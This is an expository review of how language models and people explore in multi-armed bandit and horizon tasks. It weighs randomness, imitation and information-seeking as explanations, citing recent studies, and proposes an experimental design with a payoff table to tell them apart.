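Random choices can produce most of the outward signs of exploration. A language model's *temperature* controls how random its choice of words is. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a bandit for 500 pulls at different temperatures, with 20 runs at each. At temperature 0, in 90 per cent of runs, the model never pulled the best arm in the second half. At 1.5, it pulled the best arm at least once in the second half of every run, and that arm's share of all pulls rose from 10 to 67.5 per cent. The average reward rose from 0.414 to 0.518, slightly more than ε-greedy earned. Exploration and reward both improved, even though raising the temperature cannot have taught the model anything about the value of information.

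**Imitation.** Language models learn from text in which people and algorithms explore, so they may try new arms because that is what usually happens in such text. One of Austin and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. OLMo explored when the prompt called the task a multi-armed bandit, but hardly explored when the same formal problem was presented as choosing fields to farm or clothes to recommend.

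Imitation can also fail under unfamiliar conditions. Chen and colleagues trained one model on worked examples of the upper confidence bound in bandits where every reward was 1 or 0. When given negative rewards, the model often miscalculated the bounds and then did not use the results.

A model's stated plans are a poor guide to whether it is imitating. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose experiments from large sets of candidates. The task is more complicated than a bandit problem but involves the same trade-off. The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, but without extra tools, the strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not predict how new or unusual its choices were. The models tended to choose candidates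 close to those already in the prompt.

Akke and colleagues argue that the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the ability. As evidence, they report that telling the models to explore had no effect, but that giving them a statistical tool and removing past results from the prompt made their choices about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling. This is good evidence that the prompt's contents limit the models' exploration, but weaker evidence of sincerity, since a model that had only learned to write like a careful scientist would also write about exploring.

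In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five language models in a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements. Three of the models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, which suggests that they had trouble generating new ones.

**Valuing information.** The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments with people, using a design called the *horizon task*. The player first makes four prescribed pulls on two slot machines, split either two and two or one and three. The player then has either one free pull or six. Information from the first free pull can improve later choices only when the player has six. The experimenter compares that first free pull in the two cases, because at that point the player has seen the same amount of evidence in both.

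As a rough guide to optimal play, suppose two arms have normally distributed payoffs, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the agent has pulled one arm once and the other three times. With two pulls left, it should choose the less familiar arm as long as that arm's estimated payoff is no more than about 0.07 lower. With one pull left, it should choose the arm with the higher estimated payoff.

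The prescribed pulls also reveal randomness in a player's choices. After two pulls on each machine, both are equally informative, so a player who picks the one with the lower average cannot be seeking information.

In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 1,392 people who had done this task. With six pulls left, people were more willing to choose the less familiar machine, and their choices also became more random. To test whether this randomness hid a pattern, Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The networks were right 81.1 per cent of the time with one pull left and 73.1 per cent with six. Choices also became easier to predict towards the end of the longer games. People thus seem to explore both to gain information and at random, and they do more of both when it is useful.

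People, too, may seek information because it is useful rather than for its own sake. *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering* (Lidayan and Acerbi, 2025) reports preliminary results in which a model based on the estimated usefulness of information predicts people's choices better than models based on intrinsic curiosity.

The same distinction applies to language models. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimated how much each player favoured uncertain arms and how much it chose at random. Letting language models think before answering raised their preference for uncertain arms to human levels when the arms stayed the same, but the models still fell short of people when the arms changed over time. Pure randomness can't explain a preference for uncertain arms, but a model could have learned that preference by imitation.

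### A design that could tell them apart

A small extension of the horizon task could separate all three explanations. It keeps the earlier sure arm, which pays 0.6, and the unknown arm, which is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. It adds a third arm that the agent knows always pays 0.5, so this arm has the same average payoff as the unknown arm but gives the agent nothing to learn. The experimenter varies the number of pulls and whether the agent sees its results as it goes. The table gives the highest expected total for each choice of first pull.

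| Situation | Sure 0.6 first | Unknown arm first | Sure 0.5 first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pull | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten pulls, results shown after each | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Ten pulls, results hidden until the end | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that values information as a means to reward should start with the unknown arm only in the middle row. An agent that explores through noisy choices should pull the unknown arm and the sure 0.5 arm about equally often, even if it becomes noisier when more pulls remain, as people do. An agent that likes information for its own sake might choose the unknown arm even when it has only one pull, if it gets to see the result.

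Imitation is harder to detect. A model that has learned the routine "try every arm once" will pull even the sure 0.5 arm, and it will try the unknown arm when the results are hidden. But a model may have read about better routines, so the experimenter should present the same payoffs in many unfamiliar settings, with meaningless names for the arms and no mention of bandits. Some versions should also reverse the usual advice, for instance by including an arm that the agent has rarely pulled but whose payoff it already knows. An imitator should fail when its routine no longer fits. If a model chose correctly in all these versions, its behaviour would give little reason to prefer imitation as an explanation.

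No published experiment appears to have combined these controls for language models, and there appears to be no bandit test of models released in late 2026. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, was released in March 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.
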